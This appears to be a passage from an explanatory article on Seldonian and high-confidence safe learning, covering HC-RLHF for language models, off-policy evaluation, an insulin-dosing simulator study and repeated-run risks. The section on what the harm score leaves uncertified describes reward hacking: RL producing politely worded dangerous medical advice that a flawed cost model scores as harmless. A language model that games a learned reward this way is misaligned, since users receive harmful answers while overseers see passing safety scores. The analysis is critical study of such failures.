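*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data and might sacrifice a lot of performance for fairness. It attributes these problems to both the high-probability guarantee and RobinHood's black-box search, which tries candidate policies without using the slope of the objective. The search, at least, can be replaced with gradient descent, as it was in the rerun of the grade study, where Seldonian ML needed slightly less data than the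 2019 version.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Metevier and colleagues objected that it leaned too heavily on the word "fair", since its real contribution was to make a model satisfy chosen statistical properties. A policy can satisfy the user's formula and still be unfair in some other way. The formula in the grade and loan studies at least used recorded facts, such as grades and approvals, whereas for language models even the measurement of harm comes from a model.

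### Training a language model under a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model's answers match what people prefer. Usually, a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, scored the two separately and limited average harm, but did not guarantee that the finished model would stay within that limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian safety test to this approach. The resulting method, HC-RLHF, has four stages.

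First, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with good answers. They then trained two scoring models on a public data set of paired answers. For each pair, one label gives the more helpful answer and another gives the more harmful one. The reward model learned from the first kind of label and the cost model from the second. Both used the same formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

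1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

For example, if the cost model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that people would call the first more harmful is 88 per cent.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The average cost plus a margin must stay at or below a threshold τ. The algorithm enforces this limit with a weight λ on the cost. The user doesn't have to choose λ, because the algorithm raises it during training when the total exceeds τ and lowers it when the total is below τ.

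Finally, the new model answers prompts from the held-out safety data, the cost model scores the answers, and the usual safety test, here a t-test, checks the average cost against the threshold.

HC-RLHF uses a much larger margin in training than in its safety test. With 4,000 held-out answers and δ = 0.1, the test needs a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations of the cost. The training margin includes a term for the small batch of answers that the algorithm sees at each step, multiplied by four. For a batch of 128 answers, this multiplied term is about half a standard deviation. The larger margin makes candidates very likely to pass the test, but it also means that HC-RLHF trains under a stricter limit than Safe RLHF does at the same τ. When HC-RLHF's models turn out less harmful, the stricter limit may therefore explain the whole difference, without any contribution from the safety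 test.

The experiments used three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 trained models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate data set.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If the true failure rate were exactly 10 per cent, 30 independent trials would all succeed about 4 per cent of the time. The actual trials were not fully independent, because they resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad model.

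Another experiment varied the threshold for LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the test. The older method, Safe RLHF, met the limit at the usual threshold of 0 and at −4 and −7, but missed it at −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met the limit at all five. The researchers ran each comparison only once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

HC-RLHF also did well on helpfulness. Among prompts where the cost model rated both methods' answers safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70 per cent of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. But the cost and reward models also guided the training, so high scores from them are to be expected.

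GPT-4o mini, a language model with no part in the training, gave a more independent opinion. It compared answers to 100 new prompts, again for LLaMA3.2-3B:

| HC-RLHF compared with Safe RLHF | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |

The lead on harmlessness is modest. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap at least this large between wins and losses would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The lead was similar with Qwen2.5-3B, at 49 to 33. Both methods easily beat the original fine-tuned models, so most of the improvement seems to come from having any limit on harm, which Safe RLHF already had.

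### What the harm score leaves uncertified

The guarantee in HC-RLHF applies to the average score from the cost model. The safety test can't show whether people would find the answers harmless.

Testing on held-out prompts can detect a model that did well in training by luck, but the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives low harm scores to dangerous medical advice written in a polite tone. Reinforcement learning will tend to produce such answers, since they earn reward with little penalty. They will also get low harm scores on the held-out prompts, so the model will pass the test with high confidence. Adding more test prompts would estimate the average harm score more precisely, but it wouldn't correct the cost model's errors.

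The researchers note that when a language model is trained too hard against a learned helpfulness reward, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Nothing in the method prevents the same thing from happening with the harm score.

Another weakness is that the formula for training the cost model doesn't fix where zero falls on the scale. It uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one could add 5 to every score, or a different amount for each prompt, without changing how well the model fits the labels. Safe RLHF had extra terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, yet its experiments still treat zero as the line between safe and harmful. A threshold of 0 therefore lacks the plain meaning that 0.05 grade points had, and −4 or −12 is even harder to interpret.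 This removes part of the advantage of a limit over a penalty weight, which was that the user could understand the number.

Even if we accept the scores, HC-RLHF still gives some harmful answers. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, between 1 and 3 per cent of its answers scored above zero. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average score. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the data, but people trying to get harmful answers will send a different mix.

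Human labels could fix the first two problems. Suppose people labelled each of the 4,000 test answers as harmful or not. With δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points, so a model with up to 132 harmful answers would pass under a limit of 5 per cent. This test would bound the rate of answers that people judge harmful, without assuming a normal distribution. The labellers would make mistakes too, and every new candidate would need new labels. But 4,000 labels is not many for a company that trains language models, and the cost model could still guide training, where its errors would do less damage.

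### The toolkit and real use

Hoag and colleagues describe the Seldonian Toolkit, a free set of Python libraries for trying these methods. Its Engine trains a model and runs the safety test. Its Experiments library shows how accuracy, the rate of returning a solution and the rate of breaking the limit change with the amount of data. A graphical interface lets people build a constraint by dragging blocks or start from one of five ready-made fairness rules.

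The toolkit's demonstration uses an invented data set of house prices, and the user wants predictions to be equally accurate in two postcodes. Ordinary line fitting always violated this requirement, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. However, the Seldonian algorithm returned nothing until it had about 1,000 records, and its predictions were less accurate. A developer can run the same comparison on their own data before deciding whether the guarantee justifies the lower accuracy and the need for more data.

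According to *Tutorial E*, the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so its guarantees are approximate. It can train neural networks and other models with a fixed set of parameters, but not random forests or support vector machines, according to Seldonian ML's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the framework to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, a setting where most earlier algorithms did not guarantee reliability. Other extensions cover sequences of decisions and populations that change after training.

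None of this work documents a hospital, bank, court or AI company relying on a Seldonian algorithm, so the evidence that the guarantees hold comes from simulations and from past data split into training and test sets. The only users that Hoag and colleagues name are six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts. The project's home page mentions insulin pumps, sepsis treatment, loans and criminal sentencing, but only as research studies or possible uses. Thomas and colleagues say that nobody should deploy their learned classifiers and policies as they stand.

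## How can a new policy be judged from data gathered under the old one?

Researchers can test a new way of predicting grades on old student records, because a student's grade doesn't depend on the prediction. A new dosing policy is harder to test because it gives different doses, which lead to blood sugar readings that the old records don't contain. Counting the harmful days in those records gives only the old policy's harm rate.

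The safety test exists to avoid having to run a new policy to find out how much harm it does. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how one policy would do from records made under another. It can work if the baseline policy sometimes took the actions that the new policy would take more often. Importance weighting then counts the records of those actions more heavily.

### One decision

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, once per case. Let p be the baseline's probability of an action, q the new policy's probability of it, and h the average harm that follows it. The new policy's harm rate is

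q(A) × h(A) + q(B) × h(B).

Multiplying and dividing each term by the baseline's probability gives

p(A) × [q(A)/p(A)] × h(A) + p(B) × [q(B)/p(B)] × h(B).

Both lines have the same value, and the second is an average over cases that the baseline handled, with the harm in each case multiplied by a weight, q/p, for the action taken. To estimate it, we multiply the harm in each old record by its weight and take the average. If the probabilities depend on the situation, we use the ones for each record's situation. As long as the baseline sometimes takes every action the new policy might take, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many data sets.

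Importance weighting doesn't require knowing h in advance, but it does require knowing p. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping with Models* that medical records may show which treatments a doctor chose without showing how likely the doctor was to choose them. Importance weighting can't use such records.

Now suppose the baseline chooses B in 1 per cent of cases and a new policy chooses it in 50 per cent. Each recorded B has a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each recorded A has a weight of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5. If A harms 2 per cent of the people who get it and B harms 6 per cent, the new policy's true harm rate is 4 per cent, which is within a limit of 5 per cent.

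A data set of 1,000 records contains only about ten Bs, but B makes up half of what the new policy would do. Each harmful B therefore adds 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, to the estimate. If the data contain no harmful B, which has a 55 per cent chance of happening, the estimate is about 1 per cent. If they contain one, it is about 6 per cent. The estimates average 4 per cent over many data sets, although hardly any data set gives a figure close to that.

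The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of the measurements, which is now 50 instead of 1. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin was 3.9 percentage points for direct measurements, and here it is 194. A harm rate can't be above 100 per cent, so the resulting bound is useless. Even with no recorded harm, passing the test now takes 600 × 50², or 1.5 million, cases instead of 600.

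A smaller change is much easier to check. If the new policy chose B in 2 per cent of cases, the weight would be 2 and the margin 7.7 points.

### A sequence of decisions

Many policies make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. A history is the record of one whole series, such as a customer's visits to a website. Its probability is the chance of the first situation, multiplied by the policy's probability of the first action, multiplied by the chance that this action leads to the second situation, and so on.

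To get the weight of a history, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the baseline. The chances of moving from one situation to another are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Only the policies' own probabilities remain:

w = q(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁) × q(a₂|s₂)/p(a₂|s₂) × … × q(a_T|s_T)/p(a_T|s_T).

Here s₁ is the first situation, a₁ is the action taken in it, and T is the number of decisions. Because of the cancellation, the method needs no model of how the patient or customer responds. The drawback is that the weights are multiplied together.

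Suppose the baseline picks between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy picks the first action 90 per cent of the time. Each decision multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After 20 decisions, the largest possible weight is about 127,000, for a history in which every choice was the first action. The new policy would produce that history 12 per cent of the time, but the baseline produces it about once in a million, so even 100,000 records would probably not include it.

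Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of these estimates easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They also describe a standard improvement that weights each result only by the decisions made up to that point, since later ones can't have affected it. This lowers the variance, which can still grow exponentially.

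### Tighter bounds

In 2015, Philip Thomas and two colleagues at the software company Adobe developed a bound specifically for weighted histories. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested it on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each history had up to 20 decisions and a score between 0 and 1. Among 100,000 weighted scores the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The average was 0.191. From the same data, the researchers calculated four lower bounds on the new policy's true average score, each with 95 per cent confidence:

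| Method | Lower bound on the average score |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | −129,703 |
| Anderson's bound | 0.055 |
| The new bound | 0.154 |

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound give lower bounds below 0, which are useless because no score can be below 0. Both depend on the largest possible weighted score, which Hoeffding's inequality divides by the square root of the number of records and the empirical Bernstein bound divides by the number of records. Anderson's bound depends on the largest score observed. The new method lowers every weighted score above some cap to that cap, then applies a version of the empirical Bernstein bound. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The method chooses the cap using one twentieth of the data and calculates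 the bound from the rest. In this test the best cap was around 100.

Capping is safe here because a high score is good. If the score measured harm, capping it would understate the harm, so the user would have to score each history by the absence of harm instead.

Capping the weights works well only when the very large ones contribute little to the total. In the example with A and B, the recorded Bs represent half of the new policy's behaviour. Capping their weight at 10 instead of 50 would make them count for only a tenth of it. The estimated share of harmless cases could then hardly exceed 60 per cent, which is too low to show that at least 95 per cent of cases are harmless.

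Other bounds do help in that example. The new policy's true harm rate is 1 point below the limit, so it has a reasonable chance of passing once the margin is down to about 1 point. The number of records this takes, with δ = 0.05, depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, old records | 37 million |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, old records | 190,000 |
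| t-test, old records | 41,000 |
| t-test, records of the new policy itself | 1,000 |

The last row shows that even with the t-test, judging the new policy takes about forty times as many records from the old policy as from the new one.

The t-test is also least reliable here. If B harms 10 per cent of people instead of 6, the new policy's harm rate is 6 per cent and the policy should fail the test. But with 1,000 records, there is a 37 per cent chance that no record of B shows harm. The estimate is then about 1 per cent with a small margin, and the policy passes. The true probability of wrongly passing the policy is therefore over seven times the stated δ.

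Scoring the absence of harm makes this mistake much less likely. If the data happen to contain few Bs, the new policy seems to have fewer harmless cases, so it looks worse than it is. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. They rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1 because their approximate bounds were otherwise overconfident. But the t-test would then need far more data. In the original example, with B harming 6 per cent, it would need about 620,000 records instead of 41,000.

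Another way to reduce the variance is to use a model that predicts the outcome of each action. Jiang and Li's "doubly robust" estimate starts with the model's prediction for the new policy, then adds the model's errors on the old records, reweighted to match the new policy. On average, this correction offsets the model's mistakes, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is poor. The more accurate the model is, the smaller the errors are, and the less variance the large weights add.

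Jiang and Li found the method much more accurate than plain importance weighting on benchmark problems. It also allowed an algorithm to accept more good policies without accepting more bad ones. Thomas and Brunskill soon extended it in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, and their estimates often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods.

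Jiang and Li acknowledge that no model can remove the randomness in the outcomes themselves. In the example with A and B, a perfect model would correctly put B's harm rate at 6 per cent, but would reduce the variance of the estimated harm rate by only about 6 per cent. Most of the variance comes from whether one of those ten people happened to be harmed.

Hanna and colleagues use bootstrapping, which resamples the records many times to see how much an estimate varies. One of their methods relies entirely on a learned model, and another uses the model only to reduce variance. Both gave tight bounds with far less data than importance weighting alone, but the bounds are approximate. A model of the wrong form can also stay wrong however much data is used to fit it. In their test this made the bound too low, which is only overcautious, but they warn that a bound that is too high would be unsafe.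 For strict guarantees they still recommend importance weighting with an exact bound, if there is enough data.

All these methods work best for policies close to the baseline. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) argue in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that this skews the search for better policies. A candidate that resembles the baseline can be estimated precisely enough to pass the safety test, while an equally good but less similar one fails for lack of evidence. They suggest running several different policies that have all passed the test, so that the next round of data covers more candidates. In three test problems, this improved performance faster than running a single policy did, and performance stayed safe.

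### From advertising to any outcome

The original application was choosing advertisements. Adobe built a simulator using data from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, using 31 facts about that visitor. In the simulator, the baseline policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and a proposed new policy averaged about 0.086.

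In Thomas and colleagues' 2015 test, the new bound needed 2 million histories to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new policy was better. A website like the one in the test collects that many in days or weeks, but a diabetes patient who provides one history a day would take about 5,500 years.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, turned the evaluation method into a learning algorithm that let the user choose a minimum performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm already split the data, using a fifth of the histories to select a candidate policy and the rest to test its safety, and it could return No Solution Found. The paper called an algorithm "safe" if its guarantee was exact and "semi-safe" if it relied on a false but reasonable assumption. These became the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms of the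 later framework.

When data were scarce, the algorithm kept candidate policies near the baseline by mixing them with it. With an equal mix, for example, an action that the baseline takes 40 per cent of the time can have a probability of 20 to 70 per cent. The algorithm chose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a policy to part of the selection data and checks it on the rest. This kept it from proposing policies that looked excellent on a few histories and then failed the test.

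The researchers compared the exact bound with the t-test and a bootstrap. On Mountain Car, the exact version could improve the policy with 900 histories, or 400 with cross-validation. When the algorithm ran repeatedly and collected new data with each improved policy, the bootstrap version needed as few as 50. Errors were rarer than the permitted 5 per cent for all three methods, with none in the advertising problem or a small grid puzzle and a rate below 0.6 per cent on Mountain Car. Repeated use weakens the guarantee because δ applies to each run separately, and the risk can add up over runs as it does over several constraints.

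Guarding only against worse performance works for advertising, where clicks measure both the harm and the objective. But in diabetes treatment, a policy can improve the overall score by preventing many episodes of high blood sugar while causing a few additional dangerous episodes of low blood sugar.

The 2019 framework kept the method and let the user supply a second score for each history. For policies, Thomas and colleagues defined the constraint function as

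g = average harm under the new policy − average harm under the baseline.

The algorithm estimates the first average by importance weighting.

### The insulin study

The insulin study tested this version on T1DMS, a simulator of how the body of a person with type 1 diabetes handles sugar and insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved T1DMS as a substitute for animal trials in early testing of treatments. Most of the tests used one simulated adult, who ate three meals a day, with random sizes and times.

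The policy was the simple dose calculator with two settings, the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio (CR) and the correction factor (CF). Under the baseline, the calculator drew new values at random every morning, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Without this variation, the records would contain no data on other settings, but varying the settings also carries risks for the patient during data collection.

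The algorithm considered 27 new policies. Each drew its settings from a rectangle within the baseline's range, covering a quarter of that range's area. The calculator drew the settings only once a day, so each day had a single weight, with no other weights to multiply it by.

The weights were also unusually small. A setting inside a candidate's rectangle is four times as likely under that candidate as under the baseline, and a setting outside it never occurs under the candidate. Ordinary importance weighting would therefore multiply days inside the rectangle by 4 and the others by 0. The researchers used a variant that amounts to averaging only the days inside the rectangle, about 45 out of 180. This is a much easier problem than the one with A and B, which helps explain how a few months of data could be enough.

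Harm from low blood sugar was measured as the squared distance below a target of 108 milligrams per decilitre, averaged over the day. A minute at 54 counted nine times as much as a minute at 90. The constraint required average harm to be no higher than under the baseline, with δ = 0.05.

With only 27 candidates, the researchers tested them all on the same days instead of splitting the data. They divided δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the baseline, whose average harm also had to be estimated. This made each margin nearly twice as wide but kept the overall chance of approving a harmful policy near 5 per cent. The algorithm then returned the candidate with the best estimated score among those that passed. It was quasi-Seldonian because it used the t-test.

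To reduce the variance further, the researchers added predictions from a model of a similar patient. The settings that were best for the model patient would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the real subject, so using the model to choose a policy would have been unsafe. But its predictions were accurate enough to cancel some of the day-to-day noise. Results without them were similar but somewhat weaker.

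For comparison, a conventional algorithm used the same estimates and the same 27 candidates, but it had no constraint and simply returned the candidate with the best estimated score. The researchers ran both algorithms 200 times for each amount of data:

| | Seldonian algorithm | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One month of data | sometimes returned a new policy | always returned one |
| About 75 days | often returned one | always returned one |
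| About five months | always returned one | always returned one |
| New policies that increased low blood sugar | none in any trial | frequent at first, down to about 5 per cent at roughly 75 days |

The conventional algorithm's early failures appear only as a curve, without exact figures. Some of its policies also scored worse overall than the baseline, even though it was trying to improve that score, because it had picked candidates that merely looked good on a few days of data.

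Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside in this case. The Seldonian algorithm began to return policies regularly at about the time when the conventional one became safe. A doctor treating a real patient could not have known that this would happen at 75 days, because finding out took hundreds of simulated repetitions.

For a given amount of data, the algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, so its true failure rate for this simulated patient is probably below about 1.5 per cent. It was more cautious than it had to be, partly because it divided δ among 28 bounds. Without the model's predictions, it sometimes returned a harmful policy, but in well under 5 per cent of trials.

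The researchers then varied the constraint, running 32 trials for each version. When they defined harm as the time blood sugar spent below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes count as zero and carry little information. When they limited high blood sugar instead, all 27 candidates would have either broken the limit or lowered the overall score, so the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial.

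In another test, the baseline range was much worse (CR between 20 and 30, CF between 5 and 10) and caused both low and high blood sugar. The algorithm soon found policies that reduced both, and none of them broke the limit. How much a patient gains therefore depends a good deal on how bad the starting policy is.

Finally, the researchers repeated the experiments on all ten adults in the simulator. They kept the original ranges for CR and CF, although these were poor choices for some of the adults. The Seldonian algorithm's failure rate was well below 5 per cent for every adult and every version of the constraint, while the conventional algorithm often returned harmful policies. The evidence for each adult is weaker than for the first adult, because even no failures in 32 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

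The guarantee concerns the individual patient. Trials of dose calculators usually show that a new calculator is better on average across a group, though some members may still be worse off. Here the algorithm used one person's records to decide whether to change that person's treatment.

Thomas and colleagues warn that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. The calculator does not account for insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation left out exercise, which can change blood sugar considerably. They recommend further simulations before any clinical use, with the exact policy, algorithm and definition of harm that doctors intend to use.

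## Why can the guarantee fail while the system is still learning?

In the main insulin tests, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. But before it could return any policy, the dose calculator had to run for weeks or months on settings drawn at random from a range that included dangerous ones. Under these baseline settings, the simulated patient's blood sugar was at or below 70 milligrams per decilitre for about 1 per cent of the time, or 15 minutes a day, which adds up to about 44 hours over 180 days.

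The guarantee does not cover what happens to people while the data is being collected, so harm during that period does not count as a failure. The condition Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ concerns a(D), the solution the algorithm returns, and takes the data D as given. Thomas and colleagues deliberately limited the framework to the batch setting, where the algorithm has all its data from the start.

### Harm during data collection

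Often the learning algorithm doesn't cause this harm. Learning from records of treatment that patients would have received anyway adds no risk. In the insulin study, though, the calculator varied its settings partly so that the algorithm could learn from the results. On average, the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio (CR) was between 8.5 and 9 on one day in five, and low blood sugar was frequent in that range. A doctor who happened to fix CR at 10 would have spared the patient many of those episodes.

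Thomas and colleagues cite the dangerous settings as evidence for their algorithm. They argue that the doctor's range can't explain why the returned policies were safe, because the range contained harmful policies. This is a good argument about the returned policies, but it also means that the simulated patient was exposed to harmful settings before the algorithm returned a policy. Because the constraint was "no more harm than under the baseline", a more dangerous baseline would also have loosened the limit.

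The distinction between training and deployment matters more for systems that learn by trial and error, since they act on people or their surroundings while they learn. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) argue in *SPoRt* that reinforcement learning for safety-critical uses needs guarantees during both. A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee covers deployment, so whoever designs the baseline has to ensure safety during training.

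In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent (a system that chooses actions and observes what follows) on what it does while learning, instead of on its final policy. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

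An agent can even become perfectly safe in the long run and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe on the way. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The average chance per step approaches zero, which is the usual standard of success in the theory of online learning. But the chance of getting through T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

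and this also approaches zero.

### Actions that the baseline never takes

Importance weighting can make a rare action count for more, but only if the records include that action. A policy's support is the set of actions it takes with probability above zero. If a new policy takes actions outside the baseline's support, the old records can't show what those actions would do. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes the same basic point about logged data.

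Suppose the baseline always gives treatment A, which harms 1 per cent of people. A new policy would give A half the time and an untried treatment B the other half. Every old record is of A and gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the weighted estimate of harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per cent, whether B harms nobody or everybody. If B always harms, the new policy's true harm rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 per cent.

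The usual safety test would approve this policy. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.9 percentage points, because no weighted measurement can exceed 0.5. The upper bound is then 2.4 per cent, which is within a limit of 5 per cent. More records would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. A policy that gave B to everybody would appear even safer, because every old record would have a weight of zero, making both the estimated harm and the t-test's margin zero.

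*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves the general rule for problems with one decision per case. When importance weighting is used to estimate a new policy's reward, the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from actions that the data-collecting policy had no chance of taking. An estimate of harm is therefore too low by all the expected harm that the new policy would do through those actions, which is 50 percentage points in the example.

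They also show how this can mislead a learning algorithm. Suppose scores run from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a good policy scores −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Unsupported actions count as 0, so if the bad policy takes them at least 60 per cent of the time, its estimated score can be as high as −0.1. The algorithm may then choose the bad policy even with infinite data.

The direction of the error depends on what zero stands for. Suppose we count harmless outcomes instead of harmful ones. A is harmless 99 per cent of the time, so the weighted share of harmless outcomes is 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 per cent, and the estimated harm is the remaining 50.5 per cent. B is missing from this calculation too, but whatever is missing now counts as harm. With unlimited records of A, the two methods give these estimates:

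| Share of cases in which the new policy gives B | Estimated harm, counting harmful outcomes | Estimated harm, counting harmless outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.96% | 4.96% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The second column counts harmful outcomes, which gives the true harm rate if B never harms anybody, so it is the best case. The third counts harmless outcomes, which gives the true rate if B always causes harm, so it is the worst case. A bound based on harmless outcomes holds however harmful B turns out to be, so the Seldonian guarantee holds too, but the policy can rarely give B. Under a limit of 5 per cent, it could give B in about 4 per cent of cases at most, and under a limit of "no more harm than the baseline" it could never give B.

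Thomas and colleagues suggest scoring a harmful history −1 and any other history 0, which treats untried actions as harmless. Their reinforcement learning algorithm therefore requires every candidate to stay within the baseline's support, as all 27 did in the insulin study. The algorithm also rejects candidates that match no records. That check would miss the policy that gives B half the time, because the records of A match it, so someone has to verify that the support requirement holds.

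In practice, the existing policy often has no chance of taking some actions. Sachdeva and colleagues give the example of a film or music service with a large catalogue, whose existing policy may be able to recommend only a small percentage of the items. The requirement also applies to each situation separately, so a drug that doctors often give to adults but never to children counts as untried for children. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) illustrates the problem with a system that always shows three items in the same order, so five of the six possible orders never appear in its records.

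### Repeated runs

A hospital that updates its policy every week runs the algorithm again each time. Since δ limits the chance of a harmful result in a single run, the chance of at least one harmful result in k runs can be as high as

min(1, kδ).

This follows from Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. With δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one failure is at most 50 per cent after ten runs. After 20 runs, or about five months of weekly runs, the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything.

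The real risk may be much lower, because the tests are often more cautious than necessary. If the 20 runs are independent, the risk is at most 64 per cent, not 100. But even that limit is too high to give the user a useful guarantee.

Each retry after No Solution Found (NSF) also counts as a run. Suppose a harmful candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test on any new set of data. An algorithm that keeps testing the candidate on new data until it passes will eventually approve it, after 20 attempts on average.

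One failure can also loosen the limits in later runs. If the rule is "no more harm than now" and a run wrongly approves a policy that raises the harm rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the next run will allow a harm rate of 3 per cent. The user can prevent this by always comparing new policies with the original baseline.

If the number of runs is known in advance, the simplest fix is to divide δ among them. For 20 runs and a total of 0.05, each run gets 0.0025. Under a limit of 5 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality then requires only about twice as many harmless cases in a run, 1,200 instead of 600.

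If the number of runs is unknown, each run can get a smaller share of δ than the last. For example, run i can get δ/(i(i + 1)), which is half of δ for the first run, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many runs there are. The twentieth run gets about 0.00012 and needs about 1,800 harmless cases.

Confidence sequences are another option. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for an amount of data fixed in advance. A confidence sequence provides a new bound after every record, and with probability 1 − δ all of these bounds are correct, however long the sequence continues. A user can therefore check a candidate as often as they like and stop at any time, though the margin is somewhat wider than in a single test. Each new candidate still needs its own sequence and its own share of δ.

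Thomas and colleagues mention confidence sequences only briefly, as a possible basis for a sequential Seldonian algorithm. Such an algorithm's chance of ever deploying a harmful solution would stay at or below δ, even over infinitely many runs. They leave its design to future work, including how to reuse data between runs. Reuse is difficult because an earlier safety test affects which policy people use and what data they collect next. If those data help to choose a new candidate, the old safety data are no longer independent of that choice.

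### What No Solution Found leaves unsolved

Arguably, a correct Seldonian algorithm doesn't fail in any of these cases. If the designer treats untried actions as harmful and divides δ properly, the algorithm returns NSF whenever the data can't show that a policy is safe, and patients keep their existing treatment.

But the baseline never gives B, so future records won't contain it either. Waiting can help when a candidate has too few records, but it can't help with B, beyond the small share of cases that a loose limit might allow. The user has to choose between never learning what B does and trying it without a guarantee.

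Both choices can harm patients. If B is a cure and is withheld, patients will never get it. If it is harmful, the people who try it first will suffer. A policy of always giving B would again need at least 600 harmless cases to pass the Hoeffding test, and the framework doesn't protect the people who provide them. A responsible trial would start with evidence from animals or simulations and stop at the first sign of serious trouble. These precautions depend on knowledge that isn't in the old records. In the insulin study, that knowledge came from the doctor's imperfect range.

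### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show why learning can be impossible without further assumptions. An agent has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and one that leads to low reward forever ("Hell"), and it has no way to tell which is which.

Let p be the probability that the agent chooses action 1. It has no information when it chooses, so p is the same whichever action leads to Hell. If action 1 does, the agent ends up there with probability p, and if action 2 does, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50 per cent or more. A guarantee has to hold in both cases, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 50 per cent.

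The argument assumes that the agent knows nothing about the actions beforehand, can learn about them only by trying them, and can't undo its choice. Most reinforcement learning theory drops the last assumption, either by restarting the agent regularly or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. The agent can then try both actions and settle on the better one after one bad experience. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

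Unlike a Seldonian algorithm with a safe baseline, the agent in this problem also has no harmless third action. An algorithm with such a baseline can avoid Hell by never changing anything, but then it never reaches Heaven.

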